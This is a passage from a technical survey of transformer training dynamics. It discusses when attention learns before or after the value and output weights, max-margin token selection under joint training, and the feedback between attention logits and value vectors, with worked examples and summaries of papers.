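The theorem requires the first step size to be below (d − 1)/2, which keeps every output weight under 1. The second step size must be large enough to saturate attention, and its minimum is inversely proportional to the first step size. In the example, with ε = 0.01, the second step size must exceed about 25,000. A single attention step that large is a device for the proof and does not resemble ordinary training. The third phase uses a step size of 1 and needs about 2,260 steps.

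After the second phase, the model in the example predicts about −0.20 for words with s and −0.61 for words without it. Attention is on the right positions and the two groups are separated, but both predictions are negative, so the model still rejects every word. The third phase moves the predictions to +1 and −1.

These results use gradients averaged over the whole distribution of words. With finite data, Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that on the order of d ln d + (ln d)/ε samples are enough if the third phase uses fresh samples.

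They have no proof for joint training, but in their experiments joint training follows the same order. With d = 50, the output weights separate first. Attention on the target begins to pull ahead at around step 31 and is nearly saturated by step 127. The target's output weight overshoots its ideal value while attention is still spread out, then comes back down. The staged schedule avoids the overshoot by freezing β during the attention step.

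### Six tasks

Han and Ghoshdastidar compared the schedules on six tasks, with 50 random seeds each and d = 50 wherever the task has an alphabet of adjustable size. Besides the occurrence task, they used

- OR and AND, in which a word must contain at least one, or both, of two unknown symbols;
- even pairs, a task from Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, which amounts to checking whether a string of a's and b's starts and ends with the same letter;
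- an in-context bigram task, in which the model must find an earlier copy of the current token and output the token that followed it;
- single-location regression, in which the number to predict depends on one of ten tokens.

The table gives mean test accuracy, except for regression, where it gives test loss and lower is better. All runs start from random weights.

| Training schedule | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | Bigram | Regression (loss) |
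|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| One attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| One output step, one attention step | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Output step, attention step, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

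For AND, every attention phase in the staged schedules had 1,250 steps instead of one.

The three-phase schedule matches joint training on every task but AND, and no simpler schedule does. Attention-only training scored 0.50 on the occurrence task because the frozen output weights were random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1. No average of them could realistically reach 1, so the model rejected every word regardless of which positions it attended to. The run confirms Proposition 2 in its easiest case, but it does not show how well attention would work with larger arbitrary values.

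Taking an attention step first gave lower accuracy than leaving attention uniform (0.76 against 0.86). Accuracy also varied far more across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.13 against 0.01. One would expect this if the uninformed step moves attention towards the target in some runs and away from it in others.

The example above needed three phases, but on the occurrence task the model classifies perfectly after two because of the size of the first step. In the theorem's units, the experiment's first step was about 33, above the limit of 24.5. By the formulas in the proof, a step of this size raises the target's output weight to about 1.33 and leaves the others near 0.65, which puts them on opposite sides of the threshold. The third phase was then needed only to reduce the loss.

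Under joint training, the output weights moved first on all six tasks, but attention's lag at the start of training need not last. On even pairs, attention soon grew as fast as the output weights and saturated before them. In Huang, Liang and Yang's analysis of the same task, both layers also grow rapidly in the first phase. Attention then hardly changes, while the output weights converge in direction to a max-margin solution.

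### The exception

On AND, attention-only training reached 0.94 and the three-phase schedule 0.93, compared with 0.99 for joint training. One head cannot express this task, so the model had four. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with four random sets of output weights, some heads may favour a target symbol by chance, which would give their attention a useful gradient without any output training.

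An older experiment with recurrent networks supports the idea that one lucky head can be enough. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) sorted attention heads into good and bad by whether a model with that head alone learned a copying task. Models with eight bad heads usually failed, but replacing one bad head with a good one usually let them learn.

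The AND runs also differed from the occurrence runs in that the random output weights were ten times as large, the model had a trainable bias, and two of the heads started with the negatives of the other two heads' weights, so every symbol had a positive output weight in some head. Any of these differences could have helped attention-only training, and the experiment does not separate their effects from that of the number of heads.

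The three-phase schedule lacked a reliable second head. Under joint training, two heads came to attend to the two target symbols. Under the three-phase schedule, one head did so reliably, but the second head's attention to its target exceeded its attention to other symbols by only about 0.4 on average, out of a possible 1, and this lead varied widely between runs. Starting from zero weights, the schedule reached only 0.68, because identical heads receive identical updates and never specialise. It is not yet known how many heads are needed before attention can safely be trained first.

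### The same order in other models

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived the same dependence for a regression task in which only the last token matters. They track w, the alignment of the output matrix with the correct one, and the logit gap in favour of the last token. Every term in the equation for the logit gap contains w as a factor, so attention does not change while w = 0. The equation for w has a nonzero term even under uniform attention, though that term is small for long sequences.

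*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves this order of learning for a less simplified model. The model has separate query, key and value matrices and a linear layer, all trained from random weights to detect whether two words both occur in a text. In a short first phase, the output side learns to classify every training example correctly while the attention matrices stay near their starting values. The loss is still large after this phase, and the attention matrices and output side then reduce it together.

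*Birth of a Transformer* tested a two-layer transformer by freezing different layers for the first 300 iterations. The model learned nothing from training the query-key matrices unless the output matrix had learned first. The output matrix learned the right associations while attention was still at its random initialization, although accuracy stayed poor.

Snell and colleagues tested frozen values on real text by training only the attention layer of a randomly initialized recurrent network on six classification datasets. They compared its attention with that of a normally trained network. The normal network's most-attended position was among the attention-only network's top 5% in only 8% to 19% of cases, where chance would give 5% to 8%. They then fixed attention to be uniform and trained everything else. When they ranked positions by the prediction each would give alone, which is close to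 the token score, the normal network's most-attended position was in the top 5% in 18% to 65% of cases. The attention-only network also had a frozen random encoder, so its poor agreement can't be attributed to the output weights alone.

In a copying task where every input was a reordering of the same 40 words, uniform attention could not reveal which input word went with which output word, so the output side lacked the information it needed at the start. Some of the 20 runs failed to learn. When the inputs instead used 40 words drawn at random from 60, every run succeeded.

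### Which frozen values the result rules out

Proposition 2 applies to output weights fixed without knowledge of the target, so it is directly relevant to proofs that allow an arbitrary prediction vector, such as those of Tarzanagh and colleagues. Their theorems remain true, but for some targets no attention pattern solves the task with such a vector.

The result does not apply to values learned in an earlier stage of training, because those values already depend on the target. The proof of Theorem 2 is itself staged, and its attention step works only because the output step comes first. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the common assumption that the output layer learns faster may reflect a necessary order of learning, not just mathematical convenience.

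Attention can also find the right positions when the values are fixed in advance to suit the task. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025) give an example in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, using strings of +1s and −1s where the label is minus the product of the entries at two unknown positions. Each of two heads averages the entries, and a fixed output rule multiplies the two averages and flips the sign. One large gradient step on the attention weights alone brings the loss close to zero for long strings, with high probability over the random starting weights.

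In both papers, attention has to find a hidden target, but a fixed output works in only one of them. In the XOR task, the rule for combining the two entries is the same wherever they are, so one fixed output is correct for every target. The copying heads in the previous section are similar, because copying is correct whichever token attention selects. In the occurrence task, the output weights have to distinguish s from the other symbols, and weights chosen before s is known cannot do that for every s.

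## When values are trained too, does attention still select the same positions?

When training also updates the prediction vector u, token scores change at every step, so the highest-scoring token is no longer fixed. Tarzanagh and colleagues therefore use the data to define the best tokens as those whose selection makes the two classes easiest to separate. They prove that, under conditions on the data, the regularization path still leads attention to these tokens.

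A joint result can agree with a frozen-value theorem on which tokens attention selects, the direction in which the query-key weights grow, or the speed of training. Agreement on the tokens is the weakest of these, because many directions give the same tokens the largest logits in their sequences.

### Label margin instead of token score

If attention has settled on one token in each sequence, the head is a linear classifier on those tokens. The label margin is the distance from the max-margin classifier's decision boundary to the nearest selected token, which equals one divided by the length of that classifier's weight vector u.

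*Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two sequences. One has label +1 and contains a long token (5, 0) and a short token (0, 1). The other has label −1 and contains the negatives of these tokens. The label margin is 5 if attention selects both long tokens, 1 if it selects both short ones, and about 0.98 if it selects one of each.

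When u is frozen, either kind of token can be the best one, depending on u. With u = (1, 0), the long tokens score 5 and the short ones score 0, but with u = (0, 1), the long tokens score 0 and the short ones score 1. The label margin doesn't depend on a choice of u, and it favours the long tokens.

Assumption C of Tarzanagh and colleagues requires every leak of attention to reduce this margin. Let Γ be the label margin when attention selects the chosen tokens perfectly. There must be some ν > 0 such that, for every p,

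label margin at p ≤ Γ − ν · (largest share of attention that any sequence gives to its other tokens)

The assumption holds, for example, if every chosen token equals its label times one common vector and all other tokens are shorter than that vector. The two-sequence example meets this condition, with Γ = 5 and ν = 4.

Theorem 5 concerns the pair u and p with the lowest logistic loss among all u of norm at most r and all p of norm at most R. It requires Assumption C and some p that separates the chosen tokens from the rest. As r and R grow, p converges in direction to the max-margin solution for the chosen tokens, and u to the max-margin classifier on them. The regularization path of p would have the same limit if u were frozen at that classifier, so the theorem supports agreement between the frozen and trained cases on both the tokens selected and the direction of p.

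### Same tokens, different direction

Assumption C fails if a selected token is farther from the decision boundary than it needs to be. Tarzanagh and colleagues illustrate this with three sequences, each with one useful token and one token at the origin. At first, all three useful tokens are support vectors, which lie exactly at the label margin. One of them is then moved to (0.5, 1.5), farther from the boundary. The best classifier still points along (0, 1) and attention still selects the same three tokens, but p grows in a different direction.

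To compute the change in an example with this geometry, let A = (0.5, 1) and B = (1.5, 1) have label +1, let C = (1.5, −1) have label −1, and let each token serve as its own key. The other token in each sequence is at the origin, so the constraints on attention are p·A ≥ 1, p·B ≥ 1 and p·C ≥ 1. A and C determine the shortest solution, p = (1, 0.5). The table shows what happens when A moves.

| Position of A | Prediction vector u | Direction of p |
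|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | fixed at (0, 1), or trained | (2, 1) |
| (0.5, 1.5) | fixed at (0, 1) | (5, 2) |
| (0.5, 1.5) | trained | (1, 0) |

Attention selects A, B and C in every row. When u is fixed, the move turns p by about 5 degrees because A's key has changed. When u is trained, the move turns p by about 27 degrees because A no longer affects the direction.

A loses its influence because u grows. After the move, the classifier (0, 1) gives A a margin of 1.5 and gives B and C a margin of 1. When u has norm r, the logistic loss is about e^(−1.5r) on A and e^(−r) on B and C, so A's share of the loss vanishes as r increases. Attention on A can fall to two thirds before A becomes as hard to classify as B and C. If u were frozen, A's share would not vanish, and attention leaking away in its sequence would still matter.

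Theorem 6 generalises this. If the selected token in a sequence is a support vector of the classifier, its logit must still exceed every other logit in the sequence by at least one. In the remaining sequences, the selected token's logit only has to be at least as high as the others. p converges in direction to the shortest vector that meets these weaker constraints.

The theorem assumes that attention ends up entirely on one token in every sequence, but joint optimization can leave it divided. Suppose A is at (−0.5, 1.5). The direction (1, 0), which is best for B and C, would then move attention away from A. If r rises fast enough compared with R, the best p gives A only about two thirds of the attention, which is just enough to preserve the label margin. Giving A more would be worse for C. With u frozen at (0, 1), by contrast, Theorem 1 guarantees that A's attention weight tends to one.

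### From the regularization path to gradient descent

Theorems 5 and 6 describe the best solutions under norm limits. Tarzanagh and colleagues describe the convergence of joint gradient descent as an open problem, and there are reasons to expect that gradient descent won't always follow the path of these solutions.

One reason is the relative growth of the two norms. Julistiono and colleagues prove a version of Theorem 5 in which r grows exponentially with R. Their proof compares the max-margin direction with other directions, which leak more attention. A leak of size ε lowers the label margin by at least νε, which multiplies the loss by at least e^(rνε). Since ε is exponentially small in R, this factor is noticeably above 1 only if r is exponentially large in R.

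Gradient flow determines the ratio between the norms. In a sequence with one useful token and one token at the origin, let m be the useful token's score and g its lead in logits. Once attention has almost settled, m rises at a rate proportional to |ℓ′|, the slope of the loss, and g rises at a rate proportional to |ℓ′|·m·e^(−g). Dividing the second rate by the first shows that e^g grows like m², so the norm of u grows like e^(g/2). To exclude directions close to the max-margin one, the proof needs this norm to grow almost as fast as e^g. Growth of e^(g/2) would exclude only directions whose smallest logit gap is less than half its largest possible value.

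The starting point also affects which tokens attention selects. In the two-sequence example, let the long token of each sequence be the query, as Julistiono and colleagues do, and start training from W = 0 and u = (0, 5). The long tokens score 0 and the short ones score 5, so attention moves towards the short tokens. If s is the attention weight of the long token, its score rises in proportion to 25s, while the short token's score rises in proportion to 1 − s. Once s is below 1/26, the short token's lead can only grow. The logits change much faster than the scores here, so s falls below 1/26 well before the long token's score can catch up.

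The head then classifies both sequences correctly and its loss goes to zero, but its label margin is 1 where 5 was available. A frozen u = (0, 5) would produce the same selection. If u starts at zero instead, its first update points along (5, 1), which gives the long tokens the higher score, and attention selects them. Joint training can therefore preserve a poor initial ranking. Vasudeva and colleagues prove convergence for joint gradient descent, but for more restricted data.

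Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained p and u jointly on their three-sequence example. Both approached the predicted directions, with and without the moved token. When all three tokens were support vectors, the average attention on the selected tokens and the average probability of the correct label both rose to one.

They also trained a vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, for 400 epochs. Attention from its classification token concentrated on fewer image patches as the norm of the last layer's query-key weights grew. This is consistent with attention selecting tokens as its weights grow, but they did not test whether the weights approached a max-margin direction.

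### Changing the optimizer

Under mirror descent, agreement on tokens is separate from agreement on direction. Mirror descent generalises gradient descent by applying each update to a transformed copy of the weights. Julistiono and colleagues use a family of transformations with an exponent ρ. Each weight w becomes |w|^(ρ−1) with its original sign, the gradient step is applied to this value, and the inverse transformation converts the result back into a weight. Ordinary gradient descent is the case ρ = 2. For general ρ, the corresponding max-margin problem minimises the sum of |w|^ρ over all weights instead of the sum of squares.

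In the two-sequence example, the max-margin matrix that selects the long tokens has two nonzero entries. Their ratio is about 8.5 for ρ = 1.75, 5 for ρ = 2 and about 2.2 for ρ = 3, but all three matrices select the same tokens. The solution that Julistiono and colleagues print for ρ = 3 is the one for ρ = 2.

Julistiono and colleagues trained u and W jointly on small synthetic data with each of these exponents. In every run, u and W approached the max-margin directions for that exponent, and attention on the optimal tokens approached one. A frozen-value theorem about gradient descent would therefore predict the right tokens for all three optimizers, but the right direction only for ρ = 2.

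The convergence rates apply only when u is fixed. For gradient descent that starts close enough to a locally optimal direction, the squared error in direction after k steps is at most of order (log log k)²/log k. The joint theorem concerns the regularization path, so it gives no rate in training steps.

Another experiment used complete transformers trained on film reviews. It measured how strongly attention focused on the word that decides the sentiment, such as "boring", in five sample sentences. In three of them, the model trained with ρ = 1.1 focused more strongly on that word than the model trained with gradient descent. This is weak evidence that the optimizer affects which positions attention selects in a full model. The experiment did not compare trained values with frozen ones.

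### Joint gradient descent on a selection task

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* that joint gradient descent reaches the expected attention pattern on one task. The input consists of T tokens, each a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a random set of q positions. The head must output the average of the tokens at those q positions. Every position has its own one-hot vector (a single 1 and otherwise zeros), and the query is the sum of the vectors for the q positions. An ideal head would copy tokens unchanged and give each of the q positions an attention weight of 1/q.

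The value matrix V and the merged query-key matrix W both start at zero, and every step updates both with the same learning rate η. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the whole data distribution. For 2 ≤ q < T/4, η no larger than 1/(20d²) and a small enough target ε, the loss falls to ε within a number of steps of order

T²d / (ηε)

up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the sequence length quadruples this bound, and halving the target loss doubles it.

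The proof depends on symmetry. All positions play the same role in the data, as do all token coordinates. Zero weights have the same symmetry, and the averaged gradient preserves it. V therefore remains a multiple c of the identity on the token coordinates, and the only effect of W is to make the logits of all named positions higher than the others by the same amount g. With T = 200 and d = 5, this reduces more than 43,000 weights to two numbers, c and g.

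Let s = 1/(q + (T − q)e^(−g)) be the attention on each named position. If time t is the number of steps multiplied by η, training approximately follows

dc/dt = s(1 − c/c*), with c* = (T − q)s / (Tqs² − 2qs + 1)

dg/dt = (d/(T − 1)) · c · s(1 − qs) · [1 − qc(Ts − 1)/(T − q)]

Since g cannot change while c is zero, the values again have to change first. The best scale for the current attention pattern is c*. As in the copying task of Gonon and colleagues, c* exceeds 1 when attention is between uniform and perfect. The unwanted tokens largely average out while attention is diffuse, so scaling up the output recovers the signal while adding little error.

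For T = 200 and q = 3, c* reaches a maximum of about 4.6. In a numerical solution of the equations with d = 5, c rises to about 4.5, when the three named positions together have only about 15% of the attention, and then returns to 1. If V were frozen at its ideal value, c would be 1 throughout. When c is near its peak, g rises about twice as fast as it would with c = 1 and the same attention.

If c became too large, the factor in square brackets would turn negative and attention would spread out again. Much of the proof by Wang and colleagues shows that c never gets that large, and therefore that g only increases.

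Joint training therefore selects the same tokens as training with an ideal frozen V, and W grows in the same direction. W keeps the same form in both cases, and only g grows. But the attention weights can differ greatly at the same loss. In the example, when the loss is 0.01, a head with c fixed at 1 puts about 11% of its attention on the wrong positions. The jointly trained head puts about 47% there, spread over 197 tokens whose contributions mostly average out, and its c of about 1.9 makes up for the weight missing from the right positions.

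Late in training, the equations give both heads the same loss after k steps, about T/(4ηk). At equal loss, the jointly trained head leaks about √(T/q) times as much attention, or eight times as much in the example. Training the values therefore doesn't slow the late decrease in loss on this task, but attention takes longer to become equally sharp. The loss formula also implies that reaching loss ε takes on the order of T/(ηε) steps, well below the proved bound.

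One-hot vectors need as many coordinates as there are positions. Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem for position vectors that have far fewer coordinates and are only nearly orthogonal, provided that new random vectors are drawn throughout training. Averaging over these draws restores the symmetry between positions. In their experiments, training also converged with a fixed set of such vectors, but they do not prove convergence in this case.

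Starting from zero is convenient for the proof but does not seem necessary for training. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues started V and W from random values. After training, the only parts of the matrices that remained were those the theory predicts, and each was close to a multiple of the identity.

### Freezing and then training V on the same task

In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, Wu and Cao (2026) ran experiments with a fixed V and with a trained V on the same task. The input contains N labelled points on a unit sphere and a query point, and the head has to predict the majority label among the K points nearest to the query. It takes K steps. Each step should retrieve one neighbour, add its label to a running total and record its position so that later steps avoid it. During training, the head is given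 only the correct result of the first step.

For the proof and the main experiment, Wu and Cao fix V at the known solution, which copies the label and position of the attended token. In the proof, W starts at zero, and symmetry again reduces it to two numbers, a, which weights the similarity between points, and b, which weights matching positions. They prove that a tends to +∞, b tends to −∞, and b/a tends to −2.

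The ratio arises because the query can attend to itself as well as to its nearest neighbour. The query's similarity to itself is 1 and its position matches, so its logit is a + b. The neighbour's logit is a times a similarity between −1 and 1. For the neighbour to have the larger logit on every input, b has to approach −2a. If b is already well below −2a, the query attends to itself so little that b almost stops changing while a continues to grow, which brings the ratio back towards −2.

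Wu and Cao then initialized V and W randomly and trained them together. The trained V again copied labels and positions, with the relevant entries close to 1 and the rest close to 0, and b was again about −2 times a. Test accuracy was close to 100% for K = 1, 3 and 5. With the random labels of this experiment, a head that retrieved only the nearest neighbour would score 75% for K = 3 and about 69% for K = 5. The jointly trained head must therefore have retrieved later neighbours too.

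The experiment supports the claim that attention selects the same tokens whether V is fixed or trained, and that the weights point in approximately the same direction. It does not test whether training V changes the speed of convergence. Wu and Cao conclude that they need the fixed V only to make the analysis tractable. That is plausible for this task, but the task makes agreement easy because the training target includes the nearest neighbour's position, which specifies the token attention should select.

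### One solution or several

In the tasks of Wang and colleagues and of Wu and Cao, only one attention pattern can bring the loss to zero. In the averaging task, the tokens are independent, so no value matrix can cancel the error from attending to an unnamed position while still copying the named ones. If joint training drives the loss to zero, attention must therefore end up on the same positions as with an ideal frozen V. Wang and colleagues still had to prove that joint training drives the loss to zero. Symmetry simplified the proof because a single number, g, determines whether attention moves towards the named positions or away from them.

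The example with long and short tokens has more than one solution because either kind of token predicts the labels perfectly. A loss near zero is therefore not enough to tell which kind attention has selected, and the selection can depend on the initial u. The runs from random weights show that joint training can find a unique solution without a symmetric start, but they are not evidence about tasks where several attention patterns work equally well.

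## How do attention and values reinforce each other during training?

The more attention a token receives, the faster training changes its value vector. If the change makes the token more useful for the prediction, its attention logit also rises faster. Freezing the values removes this feedback because each token's usefulness stays constant. *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models* (Lu, Mao and Nayak, 2020) studies a case simple enough that one equation links the two kinds of growth.

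### One informative word per sentence

The task is topic classification. Each sentence is an unordered collection of m filler words and one topic word, and the topic word alone determines the label. Every word has two separate trained vectors, an embedding and a key. A word's attention logit a is the dot product of its key with a fixed query vector, which is the same for all sentences. The head averages the embeddings using the attention weights and passes the average to a classifier, so the embeddings act as value vectors.

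Filler words come from a large dictionary. Each one appears rarely, and its embedding and key hardly change. For a topic word, let v be the embedding multiplied by the length of the query (which simplifies the equations), s the attention weight, and v̄ the average embedding of the sentence. With e again as the error, the two gradients have the same form as before, up to a constant factor in time and averaged over the sentences that contain the word:

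dv/dt = s e

da/dt = s e·(v − v̄)

The product s e appears in both equations, so the second rate is approximately (v − v̄)·dv/dt. The error has dropped out, and with it everything that depends on the classifier or the loss. The filler embeddings average to about zero and their logits stay near zero, which makes v − v̄ equal to v·m/(m + exp(a)). Integrating from a = 0 and v ≈ 0 gives

a + (exp(a) − 1)/m = ½‖v‖²

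The logit and the length of the embedding can therefore only rise together. With 20 filler words, the topic word starts with about 5% of the attention. This share rises to 7% when the word's scaled embedding reaches length 1, 23% at length 2 and 79% at length 4. For long embeddings, the total attention on the filler words shrinks roughly like 2/‖v‖².

The equation is an approximation. It ignores changes in the filler words and replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages, which is accurate when the embeddings start small. It also assumes that the query is fixed. When Lu and colleagues trained the query as well, the logit still rose with the embedding's length, and the curve was closer to the formula when the initial query was longer.

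### Why a frozen classifier leaves the feedback in place

The equation links the logit to the embedding but does not show that either grows. To show growth, Lu and colleagues assume a fixed linear classifier with linearly independent weight vectors, one per topic, and train with cross-entropy loss. They conclude that attention moves to the topic word in every sentence and that the training loss approaches zero.

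They only sketch the proof of this growth. Because the weight vectors are independent, some direction raises the classifier's output for the correct topic without changing its output for any other topic. No finite embedding predicts the topic with complete certainty, so the error always has a positive component along this direction. The topic word's embedding therefore keeps growing, and by the equation its logit must grow too.

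Tarzanagh and colleagues fix both the prediction vector and the tokens, so every token score stays constant. Lu and colleagues also fix the classifier in their theorem, but the scores change because the embeddings do. Freezing the last layer is therefore not enough for a frozen-value analysis, because the feedback remains if training can change the vectors that enter that layer.

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, also fix the output vector and train the embeddings, but they prove their result in stages. The first gradient step adds a multiple of the output vector to each token's embedding. The multiple is proportional to how much more often the token occurs with a positive label than with a negative one. They then freeze the embeddings and train only the vector p that sets the logits. They assume that each sequence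 contains one token that occurs only with that sequence's label, and that all its other tokens occur equally often with both labels. If p converges in direction, its limit gives the informative token the largest logit in every sequence, possibly tied with some uninformative ones.

In this proof the values affect attention, but attention cannot affect the values after the first step. The theorem also requires an embedding dimension above 10⁴⁴, even for two sequences of two tokens. Its main empirical support comes from experiments in which Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a two-layer model on film and business reviews. Tokens more strongly associated with one label ended up with larger predictions and larger logits.

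The statistic learned in that first step only counts how often a token occurs with each label, so it ignores context. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, found that embeddings trained from small initial weights generally learn such relations before they learn relations that involve other tokens. In their equations for self-attention, the attention weights also control how strongly and how quickly different tokens affect the embeddings.

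### Topic words and film reviews

Lu and colleagues tested their equation on 800 artificial sentences with four topics and 20 filler words per sentence. They used a fixed linear classifier, a trained linear one and a trained two-layer network. All three models reached 100% test accuracy, and their measured curves of logit against embedding length matched the equation. The filler words' logits stayed within about 0.02 of zero.

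The classifier affected how far training moved along the curve. More flexible classifiers gave smaller topic-word logits, because they could reduce the error themselves and left less of it to drive the embeddings. The same happened on SST2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. Prominent words reached logits of about 3 with the fixed classifier but about 0.6 with the trained one, although the trained one was more accurate (79.6% against 76.7%). A theorem with a frozen last layer may therefore overstate how sharply attention concentrates, even if it correctly predicts which words attention favours.

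To look for the feedback, they compared full training with two variants, one with frozen logits and one with frozen embeddings. Before the full model converged at around 1,000 epochs, its topic-word logit grew faster than with frozen embeddings, and its embedding grew faster than with frozen logits. Its loss also fell fastest, but this is weaker evidence because training two groups of weights can beat training one even if they don't interact. With frozen embeddings, the logit eventually exceeded that of the full model, which had stopped changing because its loss was already low.

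The feedback can also work against the topic word at first. If its initial embedding points less along the error than the filler words' embeddings do, its logit falls. It then gets less attention, which slows the growth of its embedding. In one run, this phase lasted until about epoch 370. It had to end because the topic word's embedding kept moving along the error while the filler embeddings hardly moved. In the example with long and short tokens, by contrast, a poor initial ranking lasted because the short tokens could also solve the task, and their values improved as attention moved towards them.

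Many words in real reviews compete in this way. In SST2, "best" appears in 128 training samples, 103 of them positive, while "powerful" appears in only 36, all positive. The embedding of "best" grew faster at first because the word is more common, and the extra attention accelerated its growth. But its negative examples increasingly offset its positive ones, while "powerful" kept receiving consistent updates and eventually had the larger projection on the error. The logit of "best" then fell while its embedding was still slowly growing, contrary to the formula. Over the whole training set, attention moved from common words with mixed labels towards rarer words with more consistent labels. The shift was incomplete, which Lu and colleagues attribute to sentences that contain no such word, or only ones too rare to be trained sufficiently.

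Snell and colleagues give a similar explanation for why attention weights often correlate with saliency, a measure of how much each word influences the prediction. The words whose values the model learns early also attract attention.

### Several queries sharing the same values

The model of Lu and colleagues has only one query. In a transformer, many queries attend to the same positions, and each value vector receives updates from all of them. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradients for this case. Let query i have output oᵢ and error eᵢ, and let it give position j the logit aᵢⱼ and the attention weight sᵢⱼ. If the logits and values are free parameters, a gradient step of size η changes them by

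Δaᵢⱼ = η sᵢⱼ eᵢ·(vⱼ − oᵢ)

Δvⱼ = η (s₁ⱼ e₁ + s₂ⱼ e₂ + …), summed over all queries

As with a single query, a logit rises if its position's value is more useful than the attention-weighted average. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference, eᵢ·(vⱼ − oᵢ), the advantage. Each value moves along the sum of all queries' errors, with each error weighted by the attention its query gives that value.

In this example, two queries attend equally to two positions, whose values are +0.1 and −0.1. The first query's target is +1 and the second's is −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is η = 1. Both outputs start at 0, so the errors are +1 and −1. For the first query, the logit of position 1 rises by ½ × 1 × 0.1 = 0.05 and that of position 2 falls by 0.05. The second query's logits change by the same amounts in the opposite directions. The values don't move yet, because each receives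 an update of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

After this update, the first query gives 52.5% of its attention to position 1, and the second gives 47.5%. The errors no longer cancel, so the next update raises the value of position 1 from 0.10 to 0.15. The position is now more useful to the first query, so the following change in that query's logit for position 1 is about 50% larger than the previous one.

| Updates | Attention of each query on the position with the right sign | Values of the two positions |
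|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±0.10 |
| 1 | 52.5% | ±0.10 |
| 2 | 55% | ±0.15 |
| 4 | 64% | ±0.41 |
| 6 | 79% | ±0.97 |
| 10 | 86% | ±1.40 |

Each position has specialised in one query. Unlike in the occurrence task, attention moves before the values do, because the opposite errors initially cancel in the shared values. If the two values had started equal, they would have stayed equal and attention would never have moved.

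Attention stops growing at about 86% because, with values of ±1.4, the outputs are then so close to the targets that almost no error remains. If the values were frozen at ±1, the outputs would always fall short of the targets and attention would keep sharpening. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* measured how this incentive to sharpen fades as the values improve. In one experiment, the incentive lasted up to 100 epochs. Values frozen at ±0.1 would also let attention concentrate fully, but no output could exceed 0.1 in size.

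Agarwal and colleagues describe a loop in which a useful position gains attention, its value then moves along the query's error, and the position becomes more useful still. This needs a qualification, because the average output moves too. With a single query, and with its attention and error held constant, one value update changes the advantage of position j by

η‖e‖² (sⱼ − (s₁² + s₂² + …))

The advantage therefore grows only if position j already has more attention than this sum of squares. A useful position with little attention can fall further behind a less useful one with a lot. This is also one reason to suspect that joint training can concentrate attention where the task doesn't require it, as in attention sinks.

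Other queries can weaken the loop further. If two queries attend to the same position and their errors point in opposite directions, a value update that helps one harms the other.

### What the gradients establish and what is analogy

The gradient formulas are exact for one attention head. The conclusions about what an update does are first-order, so they hold for small steps and ignore momentum, adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and noise from small training batches. Agarwal and colleagues also leave out interactions between heads and layers.

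They compare the process to expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting clusters to data. Its first step computes how responsible each cluster is for each data point. Its second step moves each cluster's centre to the average of the data points, weighted by those responsibilities. In the analogy, attention weights correspond to responsibilities and value vectors to cluster centres.

Agarwal and colleagues state that the comparison with expectation-maximization is only an analogy. Values move along errors rather than towards data points, and training updates them together with the logits instead of alternating between the two. They derive no objective that is guaranteed to improve at every step, whereas true expectation-maximization has this guarantee for the likelihood. They also argue that attention often stabilises early while the values continue to improve. The formulas allow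 this, because the logits stop changing once all advantages are zero, even if the error is not zero, but they do not imply that attention must settle first.

The main experiment uses a sequence of eight symbols in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.3. One attention head has to predict the next symbol from noisy versions of those seen so far. Agarwal and colleagues compared ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.01 with a schedule that raised the rate to 0.1 for the value matrix only. After 1,000 steps, accuracy averaged over five seeds was 20.0% with ordinary training and 24.4% with the faster schedule. The faster schedule took about 430 steps to match ordinary training's final loss.

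The model had learned very little under ordinary training by then. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.077, almost the same as a uniform guess among eight symbols (ln 8 ≈ 2.079). Since no run used the higher rate for all the weights, the gain may come from a larger learning rate alone. The experiment also had no run with frozen values or frozen attention, so it doesn't measure how much of the learning depends on the feedback. The ablation by Lu and colleagues tests this more directly.

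### When noise attracts the attention

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* that the same feedback can help a network learn a real pattern or memorise noise. They train the query, key and value matrices from random weights and fix only the final prediction vector, which leaves the feedback intact. In their model, an image consists of M patches. One patch contains a signal vector that depends on the label, and the others are random noise, with one noise patch much stronger than the rest.

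The network can fit the training images by using the signal or by memorising the noise in each image. If it memorises the noise, it predicts poorly on new data, and the overfitting is harmful. Overfitting is benign when a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still predicts well on new data.

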